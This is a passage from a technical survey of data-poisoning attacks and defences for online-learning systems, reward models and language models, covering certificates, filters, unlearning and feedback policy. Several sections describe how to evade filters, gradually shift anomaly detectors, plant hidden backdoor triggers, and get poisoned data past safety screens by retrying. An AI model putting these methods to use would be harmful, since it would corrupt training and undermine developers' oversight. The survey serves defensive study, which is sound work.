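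Bose and colleagues also use quadratic functions for λ, because finding the best one is then a convex problem, which standard software can solve reliably. They derive this problem for two learners.

### Noise, regularisation and the choice of settings

One of these learners estimates an average in many dimensions and adds random noise to each update as a defence. Randomness often helps a learner when the attacker cannot see it, but here the attacker sees the noisy weights before choosing the next item. In Bose and colleagues' formula for this case, noise can only raise the limit on the damage. Noise would also do harm in the worked example, because it widens the random swings that the attacker amplifies. Yet in their experiment on 20-dimensional averages, learners with tuned noise did significantly better under attack than learners without it. The theorem does not explain this result, so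 the experiment is the only support for adding noise.

The other learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies an item's features by its weights and uses the sign of the total to choose between two classes. Let z be an item's features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, with length at most 1. The update is

θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise

where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of regularisation, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The learner ignores items that it already classifies by a comfortable margin.

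Regularisation limits how far even constant poisoning can push the weights θ, because their length can never exceed 1/σ if it starts below that. It also makes the effect of old poison fade. With the strongest settings that Bose and colleagues tried, the direct effect of an item halves in about 2,300 steps, and with the weakest, in about 4.6 million. The effect of clean data fades at the same rate, so a learner with strong regularisation also learns less.

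To balance the two, Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise

(ordinary loss) + κ × (certified limit)

averaged over a collection of practice tasks, where κ sets how much accuracy they will give up for safety. They need practice tasks because an online learner starts work before anyone knows what its data will look like. For handwritten digits, they tuned the settings on pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then used them to separate 1 from 7. They call this meta-learning.

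### How far the tests and the proof reach

The experiments used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of items poisoned. A pretrained network turned each picture into features, which were reduced to 30 dimensions, and only the linear classifier on top was still learning. The attackers saw the weights at every step. They either flipped a label or followed the gradient to a more harmful item, in one large step or several small ones. The harm always stayed below the certified limit.

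The gap between the attacks and the limit may mean that the proof is loose or that the attacks were weak. The attackers computed each poisoned item separately instead of planning a sequence, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that didn't plan achieved almost nothing in cases where attackers that did plan succeeded.

Bose and colleagues also tested reward models on HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers that people had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward model was again linear, with features from BERT, an older language model. Badly chosen settings left it vulnerable to attack, and its certified limit was correspondingly high. This is the closest the method has come to a feedback pipeline. It covers the reward model but not the language model a developer would train with it, whose internal features would change during training.

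The proof assumes a fixed chance of poisoning, which is a serious restriction because an attacker who controls the timing can exceed the certified limit. In the worked example, suppose the attacker sends 1,000 poisoned items in a row, all +1, once in every 100,000 items. This is still 1% of the data, but the estimate stays near 1 throughout the burst, and the average squared error over the whole period is about 0.062, above the certified limit of 0.055. The attacker does not need to watch the learner to do this.

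A limit on the long-run average error also allows short periods of severe failure. A model that is perfect 99% of the time and always wrong for the other 1% has an average error of 1%. The sudden collapse that Pang and colleagues produced in an image classifier would hardly affect the average if the developer quickly restored a sound version. It could still harm people who used the model in the meantime.

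### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certificates for static attackers are more mature, and some cover deep neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one sub-model on each, and combine the sub-models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part based only on its content, so adding a poisoned item never moves a clean one, and one insertion or deletion can change at most one sub-model.

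Suppose 100 sub-models vote 70 to 30 for "cat" over "dog". Each insertion or deletion can turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. After 19 such changes "cat" still leads by 51 to 49, and after 20 the vote is tied. The answer is safe against 20 insertions or deletions if ties go to "cat", and against 19 if they go to "dog". An altered item may land in a different part, so each alteration counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and the guarantee covers only about half as many alterations.

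For at least half of the test images, the answer was safe against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can change only labels, every sub-model can safely learn from all the unlabelled images, and the figures rise to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. The drawback is that each sub-model is trained on only a small part of the labelled data, which matters more when the task is hard.

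There may be little room to improve on splitting and voting. The Lethal Dose Conjecture is that if a learner needs n items to get an answer right, a data set of N items can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the sub-models learn from as little data as possible.

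### Following every model the attacker could produce

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate how far an attacker could have shifted a model's weights, with almost no change to the training algorithm. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every batch, they calculate the smallest and largest updates that could result from any model within the current limits and any permitted change to the batch, then widen the limits to match.

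In a toy example made for this report, a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the average of each batch of ten items. The attacker can shift one item per batch by up to 1, which shifts the batch average by up to 0.1 and the estimate by up to 0.01. After two batches, the estimate can be off by up to 0.019. The error never exceeds 0.1, however long training lasts, because each update also removes a tenth of the existing error.

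Neural networks have no such guarantee that old errors fade, and the calculation uses pessimistic assumptions to stay fast. For example, it selects the worst items separately for each weight, although no single set of poisoned items is likely to be the worst for all of them. The limits remain valid but can become very wide. If an attacker can insert items of any size, the learner must also cap how much each item contributes to an update. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning, removing data from trained models, and privacy in the same framework.

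### Counting time instead of items

A limit on the number of poisoned items is a poor fit for a website where one person can open a thousand accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead and allows any amount of poison. It measures how long ago the attack started ("earliness") and how long it lasted ("duration"). It assumes that the attacker can choose when to submit an item but cannot forge its date.

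One defence trains a new model in each period, on recent data only, and lets the latest models vote. Suppose that 24 monthly models vote and an attack started eight months ago, so the 16 older models are clean. If those 16 vote 13 to 3 for one answer, that answer wins even if all eight newer models vote for the runner-up, because the result is then 13 to 11.

Wang and Feizi tested this by sorting news headlines into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. When 24 monthly models voted, accuracy fell only slightly, and a sizeable share of the answers was provably safe against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

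The guarantee depends more on how many models have been trained since the attack began than on how many days have passed. If a provider released a model every five hours, as Cursor has done, 24 models would span only five days, and a patient attacker could easily have started before that. Each voting model must also be trained only on data from its own period. A provider that keeps updating the same weights passes old poison on to every later checkpoint, so a vote among saved checkpoints would not give this guarantee.

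### Honest data that react to the model

None of these three proofs depends on what the attacker knew. An attacker who watches every sub-model and chooses each item in response still produces a data set, and Levine and Feizi's margin holds for every data set within the budget. Sosnin and colleagues explicitly allow changes that respond to the training, since their limits contain every model the attacker could have reached. Bose and colleagues classify Wang and Feizi's attacker as static, but the voting argument also works against an attacker who watches the training.

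The proofs compare training under attack with training on the data that would have arrived otherwise, and assume that the honest data is the same in both. In a closed loop, the attack often changes the honest data too. Suppose a poisoned rating makes a chatbot repeat a false claim, and 30 honest users then approve answers they would never have seen without the attack. Levine and Feizi count each changed honest item as two differences, a deletion and an insertion, so the one poisoned rating leads to 61 differences, far more than the 20 that a vote of 70 to 30 can tolerate. The theorem remains true, but an overseer can no longer find the number of differences by counting the attacker's submissions.

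In principle, voting can contain this effect. If the vote protects every answer that honest users see, those answers are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the users have no reason to behave differently. Their data then stay the same, and so does the guarantee for the next round. But each unprotected answer can change later data, which reduces the vote margin on other answers. On CIFAR-10, about nine insertions left half of the images without a guarantee, so the protection would not last long.

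Bose and colleagues' certificate has the same weakness, because it assumes that honest items come from a fixed distribution. If honest users in the worked example partly repeat what the model tells them, so that the average of their items is half the current estimate, the squared error rises to about 0.103 without any attack. Poisoning 1% of the items then adds about twice as much error as it did with a fixed distribution. The certified limit of 0.055 no longer applies. Theorem 1 could be extended to this case if the operator knew exactly how users respond to each version of the model, but few operators would know that.

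| Certificate | What the budget counts | Holds if the attacker watches? | Holds if honest data react to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | A fixed chance that each item is poisoned | Yes | Not in the cases worked out so far |
| Levine and Feizi | Insertions and deletions | Yes | Only if changed honest items count too |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Changed items per batch | Yes | Only if changed honest items count too |
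| Wang and Feizi, earliness | Time since the attack started | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Feizi, duration | Time from the first poisoned item to the last | Yes | No |

The guarantee based on earliness still holds when honest data react to the attack, because those data arrive after the attack begins and the guarantee allows unlimited changes to all data from then on. The guarantee based on duration does not hold, because a model poisoned in March can still influence what honest users write in June, after the attacker has stopped.

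### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to protect the people whose records are in a data set. The learner adds enough random noise that no single record can greatly change the probability of any result. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out that this also limits poisoning, because a false record is still only one record. If the privacy parameter is ε and the attacker controls k records, then for any result, such as a model that repeats a certain false claim,

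probability with the poison ≤ exp(kε) × probability without it

With ε at 0.1, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability by at most exp(1), or 2.7, and fifty by at most exp(5), or 148. If the result had a 1 in 1,000 chance without poisoning, ten records can raise that to at most 0.27%, and fifty to almost 15%. The limit reaches 100% at about 70 records, or at seven if ε is 1.

The limit is therefore most useful when the attacker adds only a few false records and wants a result that would otherwise be unlikely. It is much weaker for general accuracy, since ten records could raise an expected error of 5% to almost 14% without exceeding it. Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the limit allows, so privacy may protect better than the theory can show, or stronger attacks may exist.

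Many systems use a weaker form of the guarantee, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side for each record. These allowances grow as they accumulate. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 1 in 100,000, fifty poisoned records could raise the probability of a result from one in a million to about 1.4%, with almost all of the increase coming from δ.

Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who changes a fixed data set. *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators* (Denisov, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies streams in which each new item may depend on everything the learner has already released. In its game, an adversary writes two streams that differ in one person's data, choosing each item after seeing the earlier outputs. The learner runs on one stream without revealing which, and what the adversary sees must be almost equally likely whichever stream the learner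 processed.

They prove that every learner with the strict guarantee (δ = 0) on fixed streams also has it in this game, with the same ε. The same is true of the weaker guarantee for the methods they study that add bell-curve noise to running totals of gradients. It is not true for every kind of noise, and they give examples of methods that are private on fixed streams but not on streams that react. An overseer should therefore check which version a developer has proved.

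This guarantee also holds against the closed-loop objection. Honest users react to the attacker only through what the learner releases, and the game allows items to depend on those releases. Given the same sequence of released models, honest users would behave the same way with or without the attack, so the streams differ only in the attacker's own records. An honest item that changes in response to the model uses none of the budget.

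Privacy noise reduces accuracy. It makes an attacked model hard to distinguish from an unattacked one partly by making both less predictable, which is consistent with the finding that noise raises the average error in the worked example. The loss of accuracy has been shrinking. On a standard test of language models trained by federated learning, Denisov and colleagues closed about two-thirds of the remaining accuracy gap between the best earlier private method that used the data once and training without privacy.

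The protection also depends on whether a "record" means one rating or one person. If the guarantee covers single ratings, a user who submits fifty of them has fifty records. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues) extends the theory of reactive streams to people who contribute more than once. Even then, someone with fifty fake accounts would count as fifty people.

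### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and a change to one token affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts splitting and voting to text generation by having the sub-models vote on each token in turn. It distinguishes two guarantees. "Stability" means the attacker cannot change the text at all, and "validity" means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text.

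Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 sub-models vote on the first word of a reply, and 11 choose "Sorry" and 9 choose "I". An attacker can change the winner by corrupting one or two sub-models. To make "Sure" win, when it has no votes, the attacker has to corrupt seven or eight, because "Sure" has to overtake both other words.

Their strongest result concerns an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose correctly 67% of the time, up from 40% before this training. But each answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, and restoring the original speed would require running the copies in parallel.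 A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times as fast, but it chose correctly 54% of the time, and the minimum number of poisoned examples for the median request fell to 163.

The guarantees for preference training were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of three small models with DPO on public preference data. With plain voting, the text guaranteed not to change averaged about six tokens when one item in the data was changed, and less than one token when nine were changed. A more elaborate voting rule raised these figures to about eight tokens and one token.

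They also report that, on more than 90% of prompts, an attacker who changed nine items was guaranteed to be unable to make the model's first token a chosen harmful one. This figure assumes that the attacker must use the same poison against a batch of 100 prompts. For an attacker who targets only one prompt, the guarantee held on 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Someone promoting a single false claim is closer to this second case.

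These certificates hold even if the attacker knows the data, the model and the order of training, but they compare fixed data sets, so the closed-loop objection applies to them in full. No published certificate appears to cover a language model that is repeatedly retrained on its users' reactions. Ghitu and Wicker leave backdoor triggers as an open problem. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors using measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

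Other proofs about feedback concern mistakes rather than attackers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists robust methods for fixed preference data, most of which are designed for random labelling errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the reward model's weights would have to move to switch an answer between better and worse than average, and gives less influence to answers that would switch easily. Its budget is a distance between reward models, so to use it against poisoning, a developer would also need a proved limit on how far a given number of false ratings can move the reward model.

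## Defences tested by experiment

Experiments can test defences that lack useful proofs, including most filters and most ways of repairing a poisoned model. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence, and few researchers have also let the attacker watch the model during training.

### Filters

A filter discards training items that look unusual. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each set to discard 5% of the items in each class. One discards the items farthest from the average of their class. The "slab" filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line joining the averages of the two classes. The third discards items that are far from their nearest neighbours, the fourth discards items that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth discards items that a model trained on all the data fits badly.

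Koh and colleagues' own attacks got past all five of these filters, although every older attack they tried failed. They proved that two distinct items, repeated many times, can do as much harm to their linear classifiers as many different ones. The copies are also close neighbours of one another, so they don't look isolated. To pass the distance filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful data points within the filters' limits. With 3% poisoned data, the error on film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. One of the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 13% with only 1% poisoned data, but it hardly affected a classifier that separates the digits 1 and 7.

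This static attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, but did not need to know which of the five filters the developer used. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation can make a learner more vulnerable to their attacks, although it reduces the damage in Bose and colleagues' certificates.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied linear classifiers that update after every item. The attacker knows the filter's exact limits but can't shift them, because the developer sets them from clean data collected beforehand.

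Each accepted item moves the classifier's weights in the direction of its features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Suppose that, along the slab filter's line, positive items average +1 and negative items −1, and the filter accepts anything within 0.5 of its class average. Accepted positive items then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and accepted negative items between −1.5 and −0.5, so multiplying by the label means every accepted item pushes the weight up. An attacker cannot reverse the classifier, however many items they send and whatever they can see. If the filter accepted anything within 1.5, the attacker could push the weight down by sending an item at −0.4 with a positive label.

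Wang and colleagues distinguish between easy and hard cases. In an easy case, the number of poisoned items needed to bring the model within a distance ε of the attacker's target grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), so getting ten times closer always takes about the same number of extra items. A filter that only limits the length of an item always produces an easy case, because the attacker can send a short item in any direction. If someone else labels the attacker's items, the case may be easy or hard, depending on how they label them. Wang and colleagues analysed this defence but did not test it.

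The other three filters were tested on four data sets, against attackers who tried to reverse a classifier with 80 to 200 poisoned items. The slab filter could block these attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean items. An attack adapted from Koh and colleagues was ineffective because it ignored the order in which the learner receives its data.

In a second set of tests, an adaptive attacker supplied 10% of the items, at random moments, and calculated each one from the model's current weights and the filter's limits. The slab filter again worked best and the length limit worst. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean items, because stricter filters slowed learning. On film reviews, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned items. Wang and colleagues did not include a static attacker for comparison, so the tests don't show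 how much watching the model added to the damage.

The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the filter. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme examples, in which the attacker adds one poisoned item for every ten clean ones and the only filter is a length limit. In the first, the task is to tell +1 from −1. Any single clean item is enough to learn this, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean items. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean item has only one of them. A poisoned item can change all 10,000 weights at once, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items.

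### Detectors that learn from what they accept

Normal network traffic changes, so fixed limits work poorly for detecting attacks. Operators instead retrain their detectors regularly, often on recent traffic that the previous version did not flag.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector of this kind using data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector finds the four main patterns in how traffic varies across the network and flags moments when traffic departs too far from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds irregular junk traffic along it, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the same group found that a week of junk traffic, which added an average of 10% to traffic on the affected links, raised the share of attacks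 the detector missed from 4% to 24%. When the attacker instead started small and increased the volume by 5% a week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain why the gradual attack works. Each week, the operator removes the traffic that the detector flagged and retrains on the rest. The attacker starts with a small amount of junk traffic. Some of it gets through, so the retrained detector tolerates slightly more, and the attacker can get more through the following week. Each week's junk only has to look normal compared with the previous week's traffic. Huang and colleagues compared growth rates from 1% to 15% a week. The faster schedules worked within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

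These attackers followed a fixed growth schedule. Some could see the network's traffic, but none adjusted the schedule to what the detector had learned, so they were not adaptive in the sense used here. A static attacker can therefore mislead a retrained detector. Watching the detector would mainly help the attacker find the fastest schedule that still evades detection.

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues propose, replaces variance with a more robust measure based on medians. It limited the rise in missed attacks much better than the original detector and performed about as well when there was no poisoning. However, the poisoning schemes all worked by increasing variance, so they were designed to defeat the original detector rather than ANTIDOTE.

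In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analysed a simpler detector mathematically. It accepts any item within a distance of 1 from a centre, then moves the centre 1/n of the way towards that item. To make it accept an item outside the boundary, the attacker sends a series of items that lie just inside the boundary in that item's direction. With n at 1,000, each one moves the centre and the boundary by 0.001, so after 180 items the detector accepts something that used to be 0.18 outside. Checking each item against the current detector would not reveal the attack, because every poisoned item was acceptable when it arrived.

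A detector that gave equal weight to everything it had ever accepted would be harder to move. If it started with 1,000 items, an attacker would need to add about 19,000, instead of 3,000, to shift its centre by 3. But the detector would also adapt more and more slowly to genuine changes in traffic.

Honest traffic limits the attack by pulling the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of the items and D the distance the centre has moved. Each poisoned item moves the centre outwards by 1/n, and each honest item moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the centre moves on average no further than

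D = v/(1 − v)

This is 0.053 for an attacker with 5% of the traffic and 0.18 for one with 15%, however long the attack lasts.

Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with 20 real exploits, using web requests recorded at a research institute. The attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation with the exploit that needed the largest share, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

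The formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest items. Once the centre has moved, the detector may start to reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms: if the detector rejects too many honest items, the operator stops the learning or loads a safe earlier version. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.058 on average when the false-alarm limit is 0.5%. In their tests, this limit was high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. An attacker might still want to trigger it to stop the detector from adapting, but Kloft and Laskov do not analyse attacks through false alarms.

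Their attacker knows the centre's position throughout, so the limit applies to adaptive attackers. Watching seems to help the attacker little here, because the centre's position varies little by chance when n is large. An attacker who knew the starting point and their own share of the traffic could predict the position without watching.

### Adding clean data

Souly and colleagues found that mixing in more clean data did little to weaken poison, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make the poison stronger.

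In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second copy gave German answers to 72.0% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

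Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so the longer training does not explain the result. Even 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. Other experiments followed the same pattern. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
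|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading rule | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Mistakes other digits with the patch for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third experiment kept the training set at 970 examples, so the mixture that produced 15.7% misaligned answers contained a fifth as many poisoned examples as the set that produced 6.7%. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

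Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data show the model what the trigger means. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appears together with the name Michael, and training tends to link the hidden trait to the task, the more prominent of the two. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They describe this with a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model learns:

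L = 1/(1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task.

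The formula implies that unrelated clean data does not help the poison, and this was mostly true. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. Replacing half reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers to those instructions came from. Dilution can also weaken the poison once a typical training batch contains less than one poisoned example. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour.

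The experiments used small models, and most trained only a small set of added weights. The attacker did not adapt to the training run or need to observe it. But the finding is a problem for developers who test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone, because the batch may look harmless until it is combined with the rest of the training data. In a feedback pipeline, honest users might unknowingly supply the contrasting data, though nobody has tested this.

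Clarke and colleagues stopped the effect in all nine settings they tried by removing the names from every example, clean and poisoned. But a developer would not normally know which feature was the trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates and tags, but have not tested this.

### Screening and limits on contributors

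Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, if whoever writes the data can try repeatedly. A screen that blocks most harmful data on the first attempt may therefore give much less protection against someone who can keep submitting new data.

Another approach is to limit how much any one person can contribute, whatever the content, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. Kloft and Laskov's results show what such a cap could achieve if it kept an attacker's total share low enough. But with a cap of 0.1% per account, someone with 50 accounts could still supply 5% of the data. The nearest test on language models is of the filter for agents' skills by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, but the attacker did not try to imitate independent users.

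A proof supports training on a random sample of the available data, but no experiment discussed here tests this defence against poisoning. It might help more than the proof suggests if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found. A random tenth of a collection with 1,000 poisoned documents would contain about 100 of them, too few to plant the backdoor in their experiments. However, an attacker who knew about the sampling could submit ten times as many poisoned documents.

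### Tracing, removing and undoing poison

If poison gets through, a developer can look for the training items that caused the damage. Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test item would change if one of n training items had been missing:

change in error ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹g_item

The two g terms are the gradients of the error on the test item and on the training item, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A large negative value means the training item probably helped cause the error. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace poison in image classifiers, then removes its effects. Its tests include attacks that change labels and one that leaves them correct. One of the attacks by Koh and colleagues also uses influence functions, to choose the most harmful items.

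Finding only some of the poison may not be enough. Retraining from scratch is the standard remedy when someone asks for their data to be deleted, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that it fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the backdoor again. If an attacker planted 600 documents and an investigator found half of them, the remaining 300 would still be more than the 250 that worked for Souly and colleagues.

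Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for cases where the developer has identified only part of the poison. They report that it removed poison more effectively than SSD, the method it builds on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

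A later comparison, *MUBox* (2025), gave the developer a complete list of the poisoned items. Even then, the results of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. For example, when the number of mislabelled pictures to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether unlearning is a dependable remedy, especially for a developer without a complete list.

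An attacker who knows that a developer uses unlearning can also attack the unlearning process. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), users submit data chosen to make deletion much slower to compute, and later ask the developer to delete it. This wastes the developer's resources even if the model stays accurate.

A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint does not have to identify individual poisoned items, but does have to know when the poisoning began, which the attack by Pang and colleagues could hide. Kloft and Laskov's mathematical model includes a return to a safe state, triggered by a limit on false alarms. Training a restored clean checkpoint on the same later data could bring the poison back. There seems to be no published test of rollback against an attacker who sees the restored version and starts again.

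### Evidence by type of attacker

An empty cell in the table means that none of the work discussed here tested that combination. The last column is for attackers who both knew the defence and watched the model during training.

| Defence | Static attacker who ignores the defence | Static attacker who knows the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters fitted to data that include the poison | Stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried | Failed on spam and film reviews, but held on the digits 1 and 7 | |
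| Limit on the length of items | | Let attackers reach their target quickly (Wang and colleagues) | Worst of three filters |
| Slab filter set with clean data | | Could block attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of clean items (Wang and colleagues) | Best of three filters |
| Traffic detector based on medians | Missed fewer attacks than the original (Rubinstein and colleagues) | | |
| Limits on the attacker's share and on false alarms | | | Held below 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic, depending on the exploit (Kloft and Laskov) |
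| Momentum in federated learning | | | Helped against older attacks, but a later one exploited the server's memory |
| More clean data | Little effect in some tests, stronger poison in others (Clarke and colleagues) | | |
| Safety screening of training data | | Failed when the author could try repeatedly | |
| Support from several users for each lesson | Blocked the attack in 25 of 25 trials | | |
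| Cap on each user's contributions | | | |
| Random subsampling | | | |
| Tracing and unlearning | Mixed results | Attackers could slow the unlearning (*Hard to Forget*) | |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | | | |

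## What overseers of a learning system can do

Few experiments have tested a defence against an attacker who watches training, so developers, auditors and regulators have to rely partly on theory and on evidence about other attackers. They can favour measures that are inexpensive or that protect against several kinds of failure.

### How often to release a new version

Each released checkpoint gives outsiders another chance to see what has changed. Suppose an attacker gets one attempt per release and needs six to find poison that works, the most that Lin and colleagues allowed in a rehearsal. This would take 30 hours against a provider that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done, and three years against one that retrains every six months.

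These figures probably exaggerate the danger of fast releases, because frequent updates tend to be small. Suppose poisoned ratings steadily raise the rate of a false answer from 10% to 26% over six months. With a release every five hours, each version adds less than 0.02 percentage points. An attacker who asks two versions 100 questions each can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, which takes four months to build up. This attacker would get about three useful comparisons a year from the fast provider, hardly more than from the slow one. With 10,000 questions per version, the attacker could detect a difference of about one point, which takes only 12 days to build up. Limiting how many similar questions an account can ask may therefore matter as much as releasing less often. Neither limit would help much if the poison changed the model's behaviour within a few updates.

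A slower release schedule leaves more time for review, but a provider that can train, test and release a model in five hours can also repair one quickly. A provider could get both benefits by releasing ordinary updates once a month and keeping the fast process for repairs.

The main drawback is older data. Jackson and colleagues want data from the current version, and they usually receive feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. They expect users to respond only every few hours or less often as agents take on longer tasks. That feedback would be clearer, because users would be judging finished work. A five-hour cycle would then have less of an advantage.

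No experiment described here compares attacks on the same model at two release speeds. The case for slower releases rests on theory and simple calculations. That is enough to justify them when a mistake would be serious and fresh data add little.

### What to keep secret

Secrecy has the strongest theoretical support when it hides random choices, such as which ratings the provider used. It has much less support as a general policy, since many attacks worked without observing the victim's training.

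Secrecy can also hide changes that users need to know about. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that works as a medical device, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers label the current version and tell users about differences in performance and known problems that an update addressed. A doctor may need this information to interpret a result correctly. An attacker could use the same notice to learn when the model changed, but could often find that out anyway by querying the model regularly.

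Publishing version numbers and test results gives an attacker little help. An attacker would gain much more from knowing which accounts the provider trusts, which ratings it used and what thresholds its filters use. Auditors and regulators need those details, but the provider can share them in confidence.

### How to collect and select feedback

Overseers should cap each account's contributions per fixed period of time rather than per training cycle. Suppose an attacker wants to submit 250 false ratings and each account can supply five per cycle. One account would need 50 cycles, which would take 25 years if the model is trained every six months but about ten days if it is trained every five hours. If the cap were five ratings a month, one account would need more than four years at either training frequency.

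An attacker with 50 accounts could still submit all 250 ratings at once. The provider can make this harder by checking identities, giving new accounts less weight or counting only paying customers. These checks also exclude some honest users, and identity checks take away some privacy. The experiments described here don't test per-account caps against someone with many accounts, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense and Google's experience with spam reports.

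Hidden random selection works better alongside account checks. Suppose the provider waits until collection closes before each release, then secretly picks a new random 10% of accounts and trains only on their ratings. An attacker with one account has no influence on nine out of ten releases on average, and cannot tell whether a rating failed or was never used. With two releases a year, there is an 81% chance that the provider never picks the account that year. With a release every five hours, the provider picks it about 175 times a year. An attacker with 50 accounts would have about five picked for each release, and the chance of having none picked would be only 0.5%.

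The provider has to choose whole accounts for this to work, because a random tenth of individual ratings would usually include some from every active attacker. It also has to give up 90% of its feedback, a serious drawback for a system like Cursor's that needs large batches. The theorems support hiding the selection, but they do not cover repeated releases. Random selection also leaves the average share of poisoned feedback unchanged.

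Providers can also hold feedback before using it. This gives staff time to look for groups of accounts acting together, and the model will have changed by the time an attacker's rating takes effect. In the worked example of an estimated average, delay removed most of what the attacker gained by watching the model, but it also delays honest corrections.

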